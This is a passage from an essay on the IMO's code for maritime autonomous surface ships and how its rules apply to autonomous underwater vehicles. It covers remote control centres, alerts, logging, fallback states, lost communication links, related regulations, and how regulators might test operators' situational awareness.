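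They should also "always be able and prepared" to take over an autonomous function without risk to the task. This is difficult if, as Bainbridge argued, people who mainly monitor lose the skill and knowledge they need to take over. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares describe arrangements that leave different amounts to the operator. A backup operator follows the navigation data and decides when to step in, while a passive one stays on standby until the system alerts them that it needs help. The passive operator would struggle to meet the code's standard, because the alert may come before they know anything about the situation.

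A remote operations centre, from which people run some or all of a ship's functions, needs a certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators should be able to see:

- the state of the link to the ship
- which systems they can control
- which location has control at the moment
- when conditions on the ship or ashore go beyond the limits the ship can safely handle.

Two places should never be able to control the vessel at once. Anyone taking over command or a watch should have enough time to establish situational awareness before taking responsibility. If a government has approved a centre for one ship, it may need to review that approval before the centre adds a second.

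Alerts should contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert. For example, if a failed position sensor affects the autopilot, the chart and the collision-avoidance software, the operator should not have to acknowledge three alarms for the same fault. An operator with several ships should be able to sort alerts by ship and pass some to a colleague. The system should also raise an alert when critical equipment is about to leave the conditions it can handle, which gives people more time to respond than an alarm after the event.

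The provisions on explanation are much vaguer. Software should be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making, but the stated purpose is that personnel appropriately understand the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates. Training and good documentation might achieve much of that purpose. The code doesn't specify whether an operator should receive a reason for each manoeuvre or an answer to a "what if" question.

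Its rules on records are closer to IEEE 7001. The log should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions, and the operator should keep it for at least 30 days. There should also be a way to protect and retrieve onboard data after an incident. An AUV team would find that last requirement the hardest to meet.

### Lost links and fallback states

The code calls a ship's abilities and limits its "operational envelope". Individual systems have their own, narrower limits. If one radar fails but the ship can still navigate safely, the ship is in a degraded state and may carry on. If the ship as a whole leaves its envelope, it should notify the people in charge and enter a fallback state that its designers defined and tested in advance. If the fallback fails, contingency plans apply.

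A fallback should not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should have more than one independent fallback. Stopping might be reasonable in open water but dangerous in a busy channel, so the ship's plan should define fallbacks for each phase of the voyage.

This is good advice for AUVs too, since dropping a weight to surface is a sensible fallback only in open water. A plan with a fallback for each phase would have the AUV surface if something went wrong during the approach. Under the ice, it would instead turn back towards open water and float up only after clearing the ice edge. The supervisor would need to know which fallback applied at any moment, and one bit in a status message could indicate which of the two it was.

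The communication link should keep working after any single failure. People should decide beforehand which data take priority when capacity drops, and compare the link's performance with stated requirements. If the link is lost, the code calls for a fallback only "when necessary". After a security incident, however, a ship that loses communication should enter a fallback state and stay in it until a secure link returns.

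An AUV that went into fallback every time it lost contact would never finish a dive. But the code also calls for separate connectivity requirements for each phase and mode of operation, which suits a team that agrees in advance how long each loss of contact may last.

### What the code leaves out

The code doesn't cover AUVs. It applies to cargo ships under chapter I of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) and to their remote operations centres. It excludes warships and government ships in non-commercial service, which would rule out many vessels that launch AUVs. The IMO invites governments to apply the code to autonomous surface ships of less than 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable, so it might cover a commercial surface vessel that relays an AUV's messages.

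Even for surface ships, the code leaves important questions about people unanswered. Saudi Arabia proposed adding material on human-automation interaction, but the committee postponed this to the experience-building phase. The Cook Islands objected that the draft paid too little attention to the human element. Remote operators should have qualifications at least equivalent to seafarers', plus extra training, but IMO has left detailed guidance and mandatory training standards for later. The code also sets no maximum number of ships per operator.

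### What governs an AUV in practice

Much of the guidance for AUVs is voluntary. The Society for Underwater Technology has published a recommended code of practice for operating them. Classification societies offer rules that an owner can choose to meet. Germanischer Lloyd, now part of DNV, wrote rules for unmanned submersibles, including AUVs, and Lloyd's Register published a code for unmanned marine systems in 2017.

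National rules tend to cover boats. The third edition of the UK's Workboat Code, which took effect in 2023, has an annex on remotely operated uncrewed vessels. Like the MASS Code, it is more likely to matter for a surface craft that supports an AUV than for the AUV itself.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but the version adopted in 2024 doesn't apply this requirement directly to products under the EU's directive on marine equipment. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take human oversight into account when it sets technical specifications for AI safety components in such equipment. The directive concerns equipment on board ships, so the requirement's connection to an AUV is even less direct.

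In practice, what an AUV reports depends largely on the team's own procedures, the contract and sometimes the insurer. These private rules can be stricter than public ones, as with the limit on the risk of losing Autosub3. A customer could write the reporting interval, the reason codes and the age of each reading into a contract.

The United States has more specific requirements for armed vehicles. Under the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles or to mines.

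The first of these requirements is almost a requirement about awareness, because the only convincing way to check it is to test the interface with trained operators. The other two are hard to meet under water. An armed vehicle that has to stay silent can't send status reports, and a deactivation command works only if the vehicle receives it.

### Requiring information and requiring awareness

The MASS Code defines situational awareness by the same three levels as Endsley and calls for "ample time and sufficient information" so that crew and operators can establish it. IMO doesn't specify how much awareness is enough or how to measure it.

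Suppose two control centres display the same accurate warning that a ship's position sensor is drifting. In one, the operator works out that the ship will leave its channel in six minutes. In the other, the operator is dealing with another vessel and acknowledges the warning without thinking about it. Both centres have provided the information, but only the first operator is aware of the danger, and an inspector who looked only at the displays would find no difference between the centres.

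Under the code, an autonomous navigation system should also "maintain adequate situational awareness" by monitoring its surroundings and predicting what will happen. But software can miss things that a person has to notice, so a rule about the software's awareness can't replace one about the person's.

Regulators could measure operators' awareness with few changes to the code. The code already calls for remote operators to take part in realistic validation tests, and for enough detail about their tasks to evaluate their workload. A government could add freeze probes in a simulator, or count how many operators detect a planted fault in time. The second test is closer to operators' real work, and would also identify those who understand the display but still approve a bad proposal.

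Such a test needs a lot of people if the standard is high. If every one of *n* operators detects the fault, the result supports, with 95 per cent confidence, a true detection rate of at least

0.05^(1/*n*).

If all 20 operators pass the test, the result supports a pass rate of at least 86 per cent. To support a rate of at least 95 per cent, 59 operators would all have to pass. A manufacturer that sells the same control station to many shipowners might be able to test that many, but a research team with one AUV and three supervisors could not. The team could still use planted faults in training to find out which warnings its supervisors miss.

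A test of this kind is most needed where a few people watch several vessels. Carsten Haagensen, an executive at the marine survey company Ocean Infinity, describes this arrangement in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (2026). In the company's coastal surveillance work in the Middle East, a small team ashore oversees several uncrewed vessels and intervenes when needed. Haagensen considers this more demanding than traditional operations. People decide from integrated data instead of direct observation, and the company has to design recovery procedures in advance because nobody can step in physically.

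Haagensen says the team can maintain oversight only if the data, processes and decision-making support "that level of awareness". This is a company's account of its own business, with no figures for vessels per operator, missed alerts or response times. A regulator would have to ask for those figures to check whether the condition holds, but a centre could obtain its certificate under the current MASS Code without them.
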